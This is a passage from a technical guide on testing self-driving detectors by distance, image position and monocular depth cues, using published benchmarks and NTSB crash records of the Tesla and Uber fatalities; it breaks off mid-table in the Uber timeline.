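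To test the measure, the researchers recorded 1,231 images on a test track in Virginia, at distances of about 4 to 250 m, in clear daylight and in artificial rain during the day, at night and under streetlights. The main text and the supplement give different intensities for the rain. The targets were a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy, one lane to the side of the test vehicle's path. The dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see.

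The table shows the average PCD, in metres, over a range of values for both thresholds, for five detectors that the researchers had not trained on these images.

| Detector | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Dummy, clear day | Dummy, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
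| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 24 |

Deformable DETR had the longest average PCD for the car on a clear day but the shortest on a rainy night, so a ranking made in good weather can reverse in bad weather. PCD and AP can also rank models differently. On the rainy night, DyHead had a higher AP for the car than GLIP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (36% versus 29%), but GLIP's scores were higher and steadier, and its average PCD was 15 m longer.

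These averages combine lenient and strict thresholds, so a tester should instead compare the PCD at one chosen y and p with the required detection distance. The results also don't show how well unusual objects are detected, since both targets belong to the most common classes in most training data.

A few changes would make the measure more useful for testing unusual objects. The researchers took only the highest-scoring box labelled "car" or "person" in each frame, so an overturned truck labelled "unknown" would score zero. A tester should instead take the best-fitting box of any class above the vehicle's confidence threshold. Multiplying the IoU by confidence also penalizes a detector that gives low scores to correct boxes, even if the vehicle uses a low threshold and reacts to all of them. Testers can avoid this by using the IoU alone after the threshold has removed the weak detections.

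The PCD is the farthest distance that meets the condition, even if the detector fails at shorter distances. If a detector finds a tanker at 110 m, loses it against a bright sky between 90 and 70 m, and then finds it again, the PCD could still be 110 m. For braking, the reliable detection distance should be the greatest distance from which the condition holds all the way to the vehicle. Frames from one approach are not independent, so the tester also needs many approaches before treating p as a probability for the next approach.

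### Pitfalls in results by distance

Labels often don't extend far enough to test detection at long range. Peri and colleagues note that they reach 70 m in KITTI, 50 m in nuScenes and 75 m in Waymo's dataset, so scores on these datasets don't measure detection of lost cargo at 92 m. Even when a dataset has more distant labels, researchers may not use them. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* reports an mAP of 48.4% on Argoverse 2, but only for objects within 50 m. A tester should also discard detections beyond the labeled range, because correct ones would otherwise count as false alarms.

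If the mix of classes changes with distance, overall recall can hide a decline. Suppose the near bin holds 50 trucks, of which the detector finds 45, and 50 cones, of which it finds 25. The far bin holds 90 trucks, of which it finds 68, and 10 cones, of which it finds 2. Overall recall is 70% in both bins, even though recall falls from 90% to 76% for trucks and from 50% to 20% for cones. The same can happen within a single class, such as TruckDrive's "road obstructions", which includes cones, potholes and lost cargo. Each kind of object therefore needs its own recall figure in every bin.

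Distant objects are also more likely to be partly hidden behind other traffic. If a detector misses a truck at 150 m because a van covers half of it, the miss shows little about the effect of distance. Many of the labelled boxes in Argoverse 2 contain hidden objects, which may be one reason Telescope scores much lower there than on TruckDrive, even within 50 m. Comparisons between distance bins therefore need equally visible objects, with separate results for partly hidden ones.

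A single confidence threshold can remove most distant detections. In an example from Jiang, Shi and colleagues, a detector recognizes a car on a highway with confidence above 0.9 at close range. At 70 m and beyond, the score fluctuates and drops as low as 0.24, so with a threshold of 0.4 the detection appears and disappears. If the developer tuned the threshold on a dataset full of large, nearby boxes, a lower threshold for small boxes might recover many distant objects, but it would also let through more false alarms. The tester should plot recall against false alarms separately for each bin and box size, then mark the threshold the vehicle uses.

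Wide bins can hide the distance at which detection falls off. DINO's 54.6% is for objects 50 to 150 m away, and an object's height in the image shrinks by two thirds over that range. The detector might find nearly everything up to 90 m and very little beyond, or it might decline steadily, and the difference determines whether a car at 100 km/h can stop in time. If testers place a bin edge at each required detection distance and use a narrow bin just beyond it, such as 92 to 105 m, they can use the result directly.

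## Measuring how detection varies with position in the image

Lost cargo in the vehicle's own lane appears near the centre of the forward camera's image, while a car crossing at a junction appears near the edge or in a neighbouring camera's image. A detector that finds 80% of cars at 50 m over the whole image may find far fewer at the edge, so testers need results by position as well as distance.

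### Dividing the image into rings

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Draw four centred rectangles, with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the image's width and height. They divide the image into four rings and a small central zone.
2. For each zone, keep only the real objects and detections whose centres lie inside it.
3. Calculate AP from those alone.

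The outer ring covers 36% of the image and the centre covers 4%. The table shows AP on the COCO benchmark for five detectors. The figures for YOLOv8-s come from a longer list that Zheng and colleagues published with their code.

| Detector | Whole image | Outer ring | Second ring | Third ring | Fourth ring | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
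| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-s | 44.9 | 33.4 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 51.2 |

All five detectors do worst in the outer ring and best in the centre, with a gap that ranges from 10.7 points for YOLOv5-m to 15.9 for DETR. DETR and GFocal have the same overall AP, but GFocal does better at the border and DETR does better in the centre.

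Every ring scores below the whole-image figure, which may partly be a side effect of the method. If the centres of an object and its detection fall on opposite sides of a boundary, the object counts as missed in one ring and the detection as a false alarm in the next. A tester can avoid this by matching detections to objects over the whole image first, then assigning each object to the ring that contains its centre.

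The shape of the zones also affects how much variation is measured. On a dataset of construction helmets, GFocal scored between 45.9 and 50.6 in all five ring zones. With the same images divided into five horizontal strips, its scores ranged from 36.6 to 52.8. Rings combine the top of the image with the bottom, so they can hide a difference between the two.

### Why objects near the border score lower

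Zheng and colleagues tested three possible causes. Large objects appear more often in the centre, so they first compared only objects of similar size. The gap between the centre and the outer ring stayed above 10 points.

To test the effect of position alone, they then cut 14,976 objects out of the PASCAL VOC photo collection, scaled them to a fixed size and placed them in a three-by-three grid on a black background. GFocal did not do best in the central square, and sometimes did worst there.

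The third test compared the appearance of central and border objects. The researchers averaged a trained detector's internal features over each object and found that objects in the test images more closely resembled training objects from the same region, centre or border, than those from the other. When they repeated the black-background test with the two groups separated, the detector did better on objects taken from image centres, wherever they were placed.

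The researchers attribute the gap to differences in the objects' appearance and to a shortage of border examples, which arises because photographers point the camera at their subject. A training experiment supports the shortage explanation. When the researchers gave border objects more influence in training, GFocal's outer-ring AP rose from 34.3 to 37.6 on PASCAL VOC, but only from 31.1 to 31.2 on COCO.

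"Appearance" may include whether the whole object is visible. A car cut off by the edge of the photo is still incomplete when pasted into the middle of a black square, so the black-background test can't show whether objects at the border are harder to detect because parts are missing or because they look different in some other way. This matters for driving because more training examples may not make up for the missing parts.

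### Blind spots caused by padding

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) reported a case where position alone affected detection. A traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly in the image.

The cause was how convolutional networks handle the edges of an image. These networks slide a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At the edges the grid extends past the image, so the network surrounds the image with zeros (zero-padding). Some layers also move the grid two pixels at a time to shrink the image.

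Suppose a row is 8 pixels wide. Adding a zero at each end makes 10 values, and the grid covers values 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9, so it includes the left zero but not the right one. A row 9 pixels wide becomes 11 values, and the grid's last step covers values 9 to 11, so it includes both zeros.

When several layers pad unevenly, the network learns lopsided weights, and the distortion at the edges spreads inwards from layer to layer. In the traffic-light detector, this distortion produced a band near the top of the image where the network was biased towards reporting background. A light inside the band got a confidence score of 7%. When the researchers shifted the image up or down, the detector found the same light with a high score.

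One remedy is to choose an input size that makes the padding even. For the common ResNet and MobileNet networks, each side must be one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225 pixels instead of the usual 224. Another remedy is to fill the border with mirrored values instead of zeros. Retraining the traffic-light detector with mirror padding raised its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 49.6% to 57.0%.

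The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether position matters, but their tests could detect different things. A three-by-three grid puts objects at nine places well inside the image, so a narrow band where a detector misses objects could lie between them. Rings are also too coarse to reveal such a band. The traffic-light detector checks for small objects at 45 heights, so a band one step high would cover about 2% of the image and have little effect on a ring's score.

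Zheng and colleagues also tried a different padding method in the last stage of GFocal. The gap between the centre and the outer ring shrank from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but AP fell in every zone. Padding therefore explains little of the gap, at least in that part of the network.

A tester should use zone scores on real objects to look for a broad decline towards the border, and a pasted object to look for narrow blind spots. For the second test, the tester pastes one small object, such as a tyre at the size it would have at 92 m, into the same scene a few pixels further along each time and plots the confidence score at each position. A sudden drop at the same place in several scenes suggests a blind spot in the network.

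### Evidence from driving cameras

None of the five datasets in the zone study contains driving images, and no photographer aims a camera fixed to a vehicle. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) shows that objects in the driving dataset KITTI form a band along the horizon. If a shortage of examples causes weak zones, a driving detector may be weakest well above and below that band.

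Few studies of driving detectors have checked whether detection varies with position in the image. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, examined a long list of possible causes of missed pedestrians. The list includes wind direction but not the pedestrian's bearing or position in the image.

The clearest results concern the regions where the views of two cameras overlap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Graph-DETR3D*, split the objects in the driving dataset nuScenes by whether they lay in such a region:

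| Detector | All objects | Outside overlaps | In overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.1% mAP | 32.2% mAP | 22.6% mAP |
| DETR3D | 32.5% mAP | 32.9% mAP | 23.3% mAP |

Weaker detection where camera views overlap has little effect on the overall score, because *DETR3D* (2021) reports that only 9.7% of the labelled boxes are in these regions. Objects there are often truncated, meaning that the edge of the image cuts off part of them. Chen and colleagues note that truncated objects are usually close to the vehicle, so greater distance is unlikely to explain the weaker detection.

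A system can recover some of the loss by recognizing that two partial views show the same object. *Joint object detection and re-identification for 3D obstacle multi-camera systems* (2023) reports that this raised AP by up to 8.4% for cars in areas where camera views overlap. These detectors are several years old, so a tester should measure the loss again on the system under test.

Overlaps are especially dangerous at junctions, because a crossing vehicle on a collision course keeps a constant bearing. Suppose a car has six evenly spaced cameras, one of them pointing straight ahead, so that neighboring views meet 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. If the car drives at 50 km/h, the edge of the image may split a vehicle crossing at 29 km/h in every frame.

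### Fisheye lenses and blur

Many cars also carry fisheye cameras, which capture more than 180 degrees but show each object in fewer pixels. In *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded the same simulated drives with six ordinary cameras and four fisheye ones. Objects covered about 15% as much area in the fisheye images as in the ordinary ones. The detector BEVDet scored 50.6% mAP with the ordinary cameras, while a version designed for fisheye images scored 38.2%.

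The researchers also compared two ways of mounting a pair of fisheye cameras. Each lens has a 220-degree field of view, so either pair covers the car's whole surroundings. Most vehicles are ahead of or behind the car, which puts them near the middle of the image if the cameras face forwards and backwards, and near the edge if they face sideways. Turning the cameras sideways lowered mAP from 32.4% to 31.5% for one detector and from 28.9% to 24.4% for another. The traffic and its distances were the same for both mountings, so this is fairly good evidence that detection is worse near the edge of the image, though only in simulation and within 48 m.

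Upright objects also appear tilted near the edge of a fisheye image. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) shows bicycles that stand on level ground but appear to lean at different angles depending on where they are in the image. An ordinary object can therefore appear to be in an unusual pose.

Tilting affects the scoring too, because an upright box drawn around a leaning object includes a lot of background. *FisheyeDetNet* (Sistu and Yogamani, 2024) got better results by outlining objects with polygons. A tester who compares upright boxes should check whether a low score at the edge of the image comes from missed objects or only from poorly fitting boxes.

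Blur varies across the image as well, even with ordinary lenses. Müller, Brummel and Braun (2021), in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms*, simulated lens blur in images from BDD100K, a driving dataset. They measured its effect with a recall figure for every pixel:

recall at a pixel = found objects covering the pixel ÷ real objects covering the pixel

According to the fisheye survey, AP fell from 87.2% to 84.8% when the lens was out of focus in one direction and to 82.7% when it was out of focus in the other. The loss grew towards the centre of the image in the first case and towards the edges in the second. Even the smaller overall loss of 2.4 points could be serious, because a fast vehicle must find distant cargo near the centre. The sharp and blurred images show the same objects, so neither distance nor the mix of objects can explain the difference.

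The effect is harder to predict with real lenses. In *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, Molloy, Müller and colleagues photographed pedestrians and cars out to 100 m and found that blur harmed detection of small objects most. Manufacturing can leave each copy of the same camera focused slightly differently, so a tester should repeat the zone tests with several copies.

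### Choosing zones for driving

Bearing zones can follow the bearings in the table of required detection distances. A zone of 0 to 6 degrees would cover objects in the vehicle's own lane, 6 to 20 degrees would cover a child running out, and 20 to 75 degrees would cover crossing cars. Areas where camera views overlap would have separate results.

If the recordings include measured object positions, the tester can calculate each object's bearing from them. Otherwise, a program can assign objects to regions drawn once on a reference image. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) did this with five regions, and the assignments matched human labels for 98.4% of 4,439 objects. Most disagreements involved neighbouring regions.

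Zones by height need more care, because horizontal strips would mostly sort objects by distance. With the truck camera from the earlier examples, mounted 2.5 m above a flat road and with a focal length of 3,880 pixels, the base of an object is 194 pixels below the horizon at 50 m, 97 at 100 m and 49 at 200 m.

A better choice is to record whether an object lies entirely below the horizon, crosses it or lies entirely above it. On a flat road, any point at the camera's height appears on the horizon, at any distance. With the camera 2.5 m above the road, a loose tyre is always below the horizon, a trailer 4 m high always crosses it, and a traffic light 5 m up is always above it.

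These zones still separate short objects from tall ones, so the tester also needs to place the same object in more than one zone, which a hill makes possible. If the road starts to climb at 5% from 20 m ahead of the truck, a tyre 100 m away lies 4 m higher than the road under the truck, so it appears above the horizon. The tester can compare it with the same tyre 100 m away on a flat road. Some camera detectors use vertical position as a cue to distance, so the tester should record whether the detector finds the tyre and, separately, where it estimates the tyre to be.

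Cropping can isolate the effect of position within the image more cleanly. The tester cuts two overlapping crops from one high-resolution frame, each the size the detector accepts. The truck is in the middle of one crop and near the edge of the other, but complete in both. Its pixels are identical in the two crops, so if the detector misses the truck only in the second, the cause must be the truck's new position or the change in visible background, not the lens or the distance.

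*AeDet* (2022) describes a similar check on direction for a network that combines images from several cameras. The tester feeds each camera's image to the network as if it came from the next camera, 60 degrees away. The objects and their distances do not change, so a drop in the score suggests that the network has learned to expect certain objects in certain directions.

### Holding distance fixed

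In ordinary driving recordings, objects near the sides of the image are mostly close to the camera, while objects straight ahead include many distant ones. A simple comparison of zones therefore also compares distances. The table shows invented results for two detectors, each tested on 200 cars per zone.

| Detector | Zone | Found at 0–50 m | Found at 50–150 m | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
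| A | Ahead, 0–6° | 36 of 40 (90%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| A | Side, 20–75° | 144 of 160 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| B | Ahead, 0–6° | 36 of 40 (90%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |
| B | Side, 20–75° | 120 of 160 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

Within each distance bin, detector A performs the same straight ahead as at the side. Its overall result is 18 points worse straight ahead, but that gap comes entirely from distance. Detector B is 15 to 30 points worse at the side than straight ahead at the same distance, even though its overall results are equal in the two zones.

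If the tester needs one figure for each zone, both zones should have the same mix of distances. With the two distance bins weighted equally, detector B finds 75% of cars ahead and 52.5% at the side.

The distance bins must also be narrow enough to keep distance from affecting the comparison. It would still have an effect if, for example, most of the cars ahead in the 50 to 150 m bin were beyond 120 m and most of those at the side were closer than 70 m. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) shows how to check for this problem in a score meant to tell heavily hidden pedestrians from visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were farther away on average, so the score might only have been measuring distance.

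Over all distances, the score ranked a hidden pedestrian above a visible one in 91% of pairs, and distance alone did so in 62%. Within each of three distance bands, the score was still right in 89% to 93% of pairs, but distance alone was right in only 46% to 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A tester can run the same check on zones, and if distance alone still predicts which zone a car is in, the distance bands are too wide.

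Sorting encounters into bins by many factors soon leaves too few examples in each bin. Kuznietsov and colleagues instead trained a model to predict whether a detector would miss a pedestrian, then measured how much each factor contributed, using a method that allows for correlated factors. For camera detectors, the most important factors were distance, apparent size and how much of the pedestrian was hidden. A tester with thousands of encounters could add bearing and height relative to the horizon to such a model, but the model can't separate the effects of two factors that always change together in the recordings.

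Not every combination of zone and distance needs testing, because each danger has its own required detection distance. For two cars crossing at 50 km/h, this is 42 m on a dry road and 65 m on a wet one. Detector B finds 75% of cars at the side in the distance bin that includes 42 m, but only 30% in the bin that includes 65 m, compared with 66% overall.

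## Checking distance estimates for unfamiliar and oversized objects

A camera detector can draw a well-fitting box around an overturned truck in every frame and still misjudge the truck's distance by tens of metres. A system that works from a single camera image has to infer distance, mainly from an object's apparent size and the point where it meets the road. Unusual objects can make both cues unreliable.

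### Apparent size and ground contact

The pinhole relation, rearranged, gives distance from apparent size:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ image height

The distance estimate requires an assumed height, usually based on the kind of object recognized, so the estimate is off by the ratio of the assumed height to the real one. At 50 m, a vehicle half as high as assumed is estimated to be 100 m away, and one twice as high is estimated to be 25 m away. If the detector recognizes an overturned truck as a truck and uses a height of 4 m, but the truck on its side is 2.5 m high, the estimated distance is 160 m when the real distance is 100 m. A car at 100 km/h that starts to react at an estimated distance of 92 m will be 58 m from this truck.

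An estimate that is too short can also be unsafe, because the same ratio distorts speed. Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle that is twice as tall as assumed. The estimated distance shrinks at only 50 km/h, so a tracker that relies on it will calculate that the vehicle is moving at 50 km/h in the same direction as the car.

Ground contact gives the distance without any knowledge of the object:

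distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels from the horizon down to the object's base

This formula needs a flat road and a known camera height and pitch. With a camera 1.5 m above the road, the base of an object 50 m away lies 1.718 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the base seems to lie 1.218 degrees below the horizon, which corresponds to 71 m. If the nose rises by half a degree, the estimate is 39 m. The error grows quickly with distance. With the same dip, the estimate for an object 92 m away is 198 m, and from about 172 m onwards the base lies at or above the assumed horizon, so the formula gives no distance. The error is smaller with a higher camera. At 2.5 m above the road, the dip changes the estimate for an object 50 m away to 61 m.

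### How MonoDepth estimates distance

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cue a trained network uses. They studied MonoDepth, which estimates a depth for every pixel of an image and had learned to do so from KITTI. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spots in other images, such as an empty neighbouring lane. They then simulated distances from one to three times the original in three ways:

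- When both size and vertical position changed, as they would on a real road, the estimates stayed close to the simulated distance.
- When only the position changed, MonoDepth still estimated the distance, though slightly too far and with more scatter.
- When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change at all.

MonoDepth therefore relied on vertical position, so changes in camera pitch could affect its distance estimates. In ordinary KITTI images, the researchers compared the true horizon, taken from lidar, with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map. When the true horizon moved by 10 pixels, the implied one moved by 6 on average, a slope of 0.60. They also cropped images at different heights to imitate pitch changes of 2 to 3 degrees, which gave a slope of 0.71. If a network corrects for 60 to 71% of a half-degree dip, it will estimate a distance of 50 m as about 55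 to 57 m, instead of 71 m with no correction. MonoDepth also underestimated changes in camera roll.

MonoDepth didn't reliably estimate the distance to objects it had never seen, although a network that uses ground contact should be able to. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, both appeared in the depth map as flat road surface. After they added a shadow beneath each object, MonoDepth detected both, but the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

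Other edited images suggest why the shadow helped. MonoDepth detected a plain black triangle, so it didn't require a familiar shape or texture. The depth map still showed an almost complete car when only the car's bottom and side edges were left, but it showed two thin objects for a car without its bottom edge. KITTI's cars nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, which creates a strong bottom edge. A pale mattress lying flat under an overcast sky may not have such an edge.

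### Whether newer models behave alike

van Dijk and de Croon tested one network trained on one dataset, and they point out that others may behave differently. Later studies show that camera geometry still causes errors, but they give a less clear answer on which cue newer models use.

In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) cropped the middle of each photo and enlarged it, as a phone's digital zoom does. Nothing in the scene moves, so the estimated distances should stay the same. On 800 images, a threefold zoom made Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model, place the scene at about 35% of its original distance. Models that estimate the camera's focal length still placed it at roughly 70%. Two of these, Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, kept their distances almost constant when given the true focal length.

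Noor and Arifin attribute the error to apparent size. However, zooming in increases an object's apparent size and the distance between its base and the horizon in the image by the same factor, so the test can't separate the effects of these two cues.

Rendered scenes can separate the effects of size and vertical position on depth estimates. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that many vision-language models use vertical position as a shortcut for depth, and that some also do worse when the farther object is drawn larger than the nearer one. These models judge which of two objects is closer and don't estimate metres, but rendered scenes would suit tests of a depth network too. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets size and position independently, then measures both in the finished image to confirm that each cue agrees or conflicts with the true depth as intended.

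Developers can also build both cues into a model. In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) trained separate models on each cue and tested them on five driving datasets. The vertical position cue usually transferred better to a new camera. On KITTI, models trained on Waymo's data had average errors of 8% with the position cue and 18% with the size cue, but for models trained on another dataset, DDAD, the errors were 22% and 12%. Uneven ground increased the error of both kinds of model by similar amounts.

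Their combined model weights each estimate by the uncertainty of the other:

combined distance = (size estimate × position uncertainty + position estimate × size uncertainty) ÷ (sum of the uncertainties)

For the overturned truck at 100 m, the size cue gives 160 m and ground contact gives 100 m. If the model assigns three times as much uncertainty to the size estimate, the combined estimate is (160 × 1 + 100 × 3) ÷ 4, or 115 m. If it assigns equal uncertainty to both, the combined estimate is 130 m. The result depends on whether the model assigns more uncertainty to the size estimate when its size assumption is doubtful. In one example, the position uncertainty rose for a car whose contact with the ground was not visible.

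### Moving the camera to another height

Moving a detector from a car to a truck changes the ground-contact formula. Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), identifies depth as a primary source of the resulting errors. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training detectors on simulated images from a car-height camera and testing them with the camera lower and higher. The table shows 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for GUP Net, a detector that predicts 3D boxes from a single image.

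| Version of GUP Net | Camera 0.70 m lower | Car height | Camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at car height | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| Same, with true depths substituted | 34.8% | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| With CHARM3R | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% |
| Trained at the height tested | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |

The strict threshold overstates how much the loss would matter for braking. At a threshold of 0.5, AP fell from 76% to about 41% whether the camera was lowered or raised. On average, depth estimates were 0.53 m too far with the lower camera and 0.63 m too near with the higher one.

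These small errors suggest that GUP Net doesn't estimate distance the way MonoDepth does. If the original camera was about 1.5 m above the road, a detector using only vertical position would underestimate the distance to a car 30 m away by about 10 m after the camera was raised by 0.76 m. GUP Net probably bases much of its estimate on apparent size, which hardly changes when the camera is raised.

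CHARM3R averages GUP Net's ordinary depth estimate with one calculated from the point where the object meets the ground and the new camera height. In the tests, the two estimates erred in opposite directions, so averaging removed most of the mean error. The paper's proof that the ground-contact estimate must err in this way omits a term that would cancel the error. Given the correct contact point and camera height, the formula gives the right depth at any height. The measured error more likely comes from the network misplacing the contact point, which a tester can check in the image.

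### Why buses and trailers are hard to place

Camera-based 3D detectors do much worse on large objects than on cars. *SeaBird* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested six such detectors on KITTI-360. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP ranged from 23% to 45% for cars but stayed below 1% for large objects. The dataset has about one large object for every two cars, so a shortage of training examples can't easily explain a gap this wide.

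Their explanation is noise in the depth estimates during training. Most detectors learn from a loss, a penalty that depends on the depth error in metres, whatever the object's length. SeaBird adds a dice loss, which compares the predicted and true outlines as seen from above. For an error along the object's length:

dice loss = depth error ÷ object length, up to a maximum of 1

An error of 1 m therefore adds 0.25 to the loss for a 4 m car and 0.08 for a 12 m trailer, so random errors on long objects disturb the network's weights less and training ends closer to the best solution. In the researchers' simplified model, the dice loss works better once the typical depth error exceeds about 0.3 m for the car and 0.1 m for the trailer. The model assumes a linear network, a known object length and errors only in depth.

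The experiments support this account only in part. The best SeaBird version reached 13.2% on large objects, but the same design without the dice loss still reached 7.6%. Just over half of the improvement over earlier detectors therefore came from other changes, such as using a bird's-eye view. On nuScenes, where the large classes are trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles, adding SeaBird to a strong detector raised mAP for these classes from 36.5% to 40.3%, while cars scored 71.7%.

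A camera directly behind a trailer sees almost nothing of its length, yet the detector must place the centre of the box. If it estimates a 16 m trailer as 12 m long but places the centre correctly, the rear of the box is 2 m farther away than the real rear. The IoU is 0.75, which passes the usual thresholds, but a following car has 2 m less room than the planner calculates. A tester should measure the error at the nearest surface as well as at the centre.

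### Adapting the assumed size

Some detectors store an average size for each class. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Open Vocabulary Monocular 3D Object Detection*, argue that this limits how well they handle new kinds of object. Their method uses no class averages, but it reached an AP of only 2.4% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on categories absent from its training data. Many of those categories are household objects, so the figure is a rough guide to how the method would perform on roads.

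*MonoPRIO* (Davies, Meng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single average with 10 typical sizes for cars, 13 for pedestrians and 12 for cyclists. It groups the training objects by dimensions and then by appearance. For each new object, the detector blends the typical sizes according to how well they match the object's appearance, and gives the blend less influence when those sizes differ more. The detector calculates distance partly from the predicted height, so a more accurate size can also improve the distance estimate. On KITTI's test set, AP rose from 18.6% to 18.9% for cars and from 2.8% to 4.3% for cyclists.

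MonoPRIO still did worse on objects of atypical size, correctly boxing 9.2% of them and 23.6% of the others. Davies and colleagues called an object atypical if its dimensions were farther from every typical size than those of 95% of the training objects in its class. The comparison doesn't hold distance or visibility constant, so size may not explain the whole gap. The method also has no typical sizes for trucks, upright or overturned.

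### Checks to run

The table gives one test for each weakness, with the object's nearest surface 50 m away. The estimates are calculated for a detector that uses only the affected cue, has a camera 1.5 m above the road and makes no correction.

| What to vary | How | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Use a vehicle half the usual height for its type | 100 m |
| Ground contact | Raise the object on thin stands, with its lower edge 0.5 m above the road | 75 m |
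| Load overhang | Let the load project 3 m behind the rear wheels | 53 m |
| Road slope | Use a road that starts to climb at 2% from 20 m ahead | 83 m |
| Camera pitch | Brake so that the nose dips by half a degree | 71 m |
| Shadow | Repeat the approach in sunshine and under cloud | Possible miss |

The tester should change one thing at a time and repeat each test with an ordinary vehicle. If both distance estimates shift by the same proportion, the cause is the road or the camera rather than the unusual object. The tester can vary size and position separately by pasting objects into images, as in the MonoDepth experiment, and can imitate a change in camera pitch by cropping the image higher or lower. For the truck camera in the earlier examples, half a degree of pitch shifts the image by about 34 rows.

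Raised edges deserve particular attention with trailers, whose bodies sit high above the road. If the detector mistakes the lower edge of the body for the point of contact, then:

estimated distance = true distance × camera height ÷ (camera height − edge height)

For an edge 1 m above the road and a camera at 1.5 m, the estimate is three times the true distance.

Lidar can give the true distance to the nearest surface, and radar can show whether the estimated closing speed is right. For small, distant objects, the tester needs surveyed positions instead. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, so the tester should report how often, in each distance bin, the estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the gap the planner leaves when stopping the car.

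If the vehicle combines camera and lidar, the tester should also record which distance reaches the planner. When the camera places the overturned truck at 160 m and lidar detects a solid object at 100 m, the software may fail to match the two detections. A system that discards unmatched camera detections would then lose the label "truck". If it also ignores unlabelled lidar objects, the planner would receive no record of the truck.

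## Turning crashes and recalls into test cases

A self-driving system can lose an object at any stage between the sensors and the planner, and crash records show which stages have failed on real roads. The most detailed US records come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates selected crashes and can obtain the vehicle's logs. Recall filings are shorter. A company that finds a safety defect must report the defect, the events that revealed it, and the remedy to the regulator, NHTSA. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so they have often installed the corrected software before they file.

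To turn a crash or recall record into a test, the tester needs to work out what the system detected, how far away the object was, and which stage failed.

### Trailers across the road

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph (119 km/h) into the side of a trailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The NTSB found that the system did not identify the crossing truck, and that Tesla had not designed it to. At the time, carmakers designed automatic braking mainly to respond to the rear ends of vehicles ahead. Tesla also pointed to the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Later that year, Tesla gave radar a larger role in detecting obstacles.

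In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit another crossing trailer at nearly 70 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. The NTSB reported that the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and the car neither warned the driver nor braked. This car had different cameras and software from the 2016 one, so the second crash was not simply the result of an old fault that Tesla had failed to fix.

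Detection failed in both crashes, which happened at high speed. A car needs about 124 m to react and stop from 74 mph on a dry road, and about 110 m from just under 70 mph. The matching test puts a pale-sided trailer side-on across the lane at those distances, against a bright sky. The tester should repeat the approach with a dark trailer and an empty flatbed, and with the trailer both moving and standing still. The test also needs to check the distance estimate, which the raised edge of a trailer's body can distort. Tests that used only the rears of trailers would have missed both failures.

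### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The table summarizes the timeline the NTSB published from the car's logs, with distances calculated from the recorded speeds and rounded to the nearest 5 m.

| Time before impact | Distance | Class | Predicted path |
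|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 75 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 75 to 50 m | Vehicle and other in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
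| 1.2 s | 20 m | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

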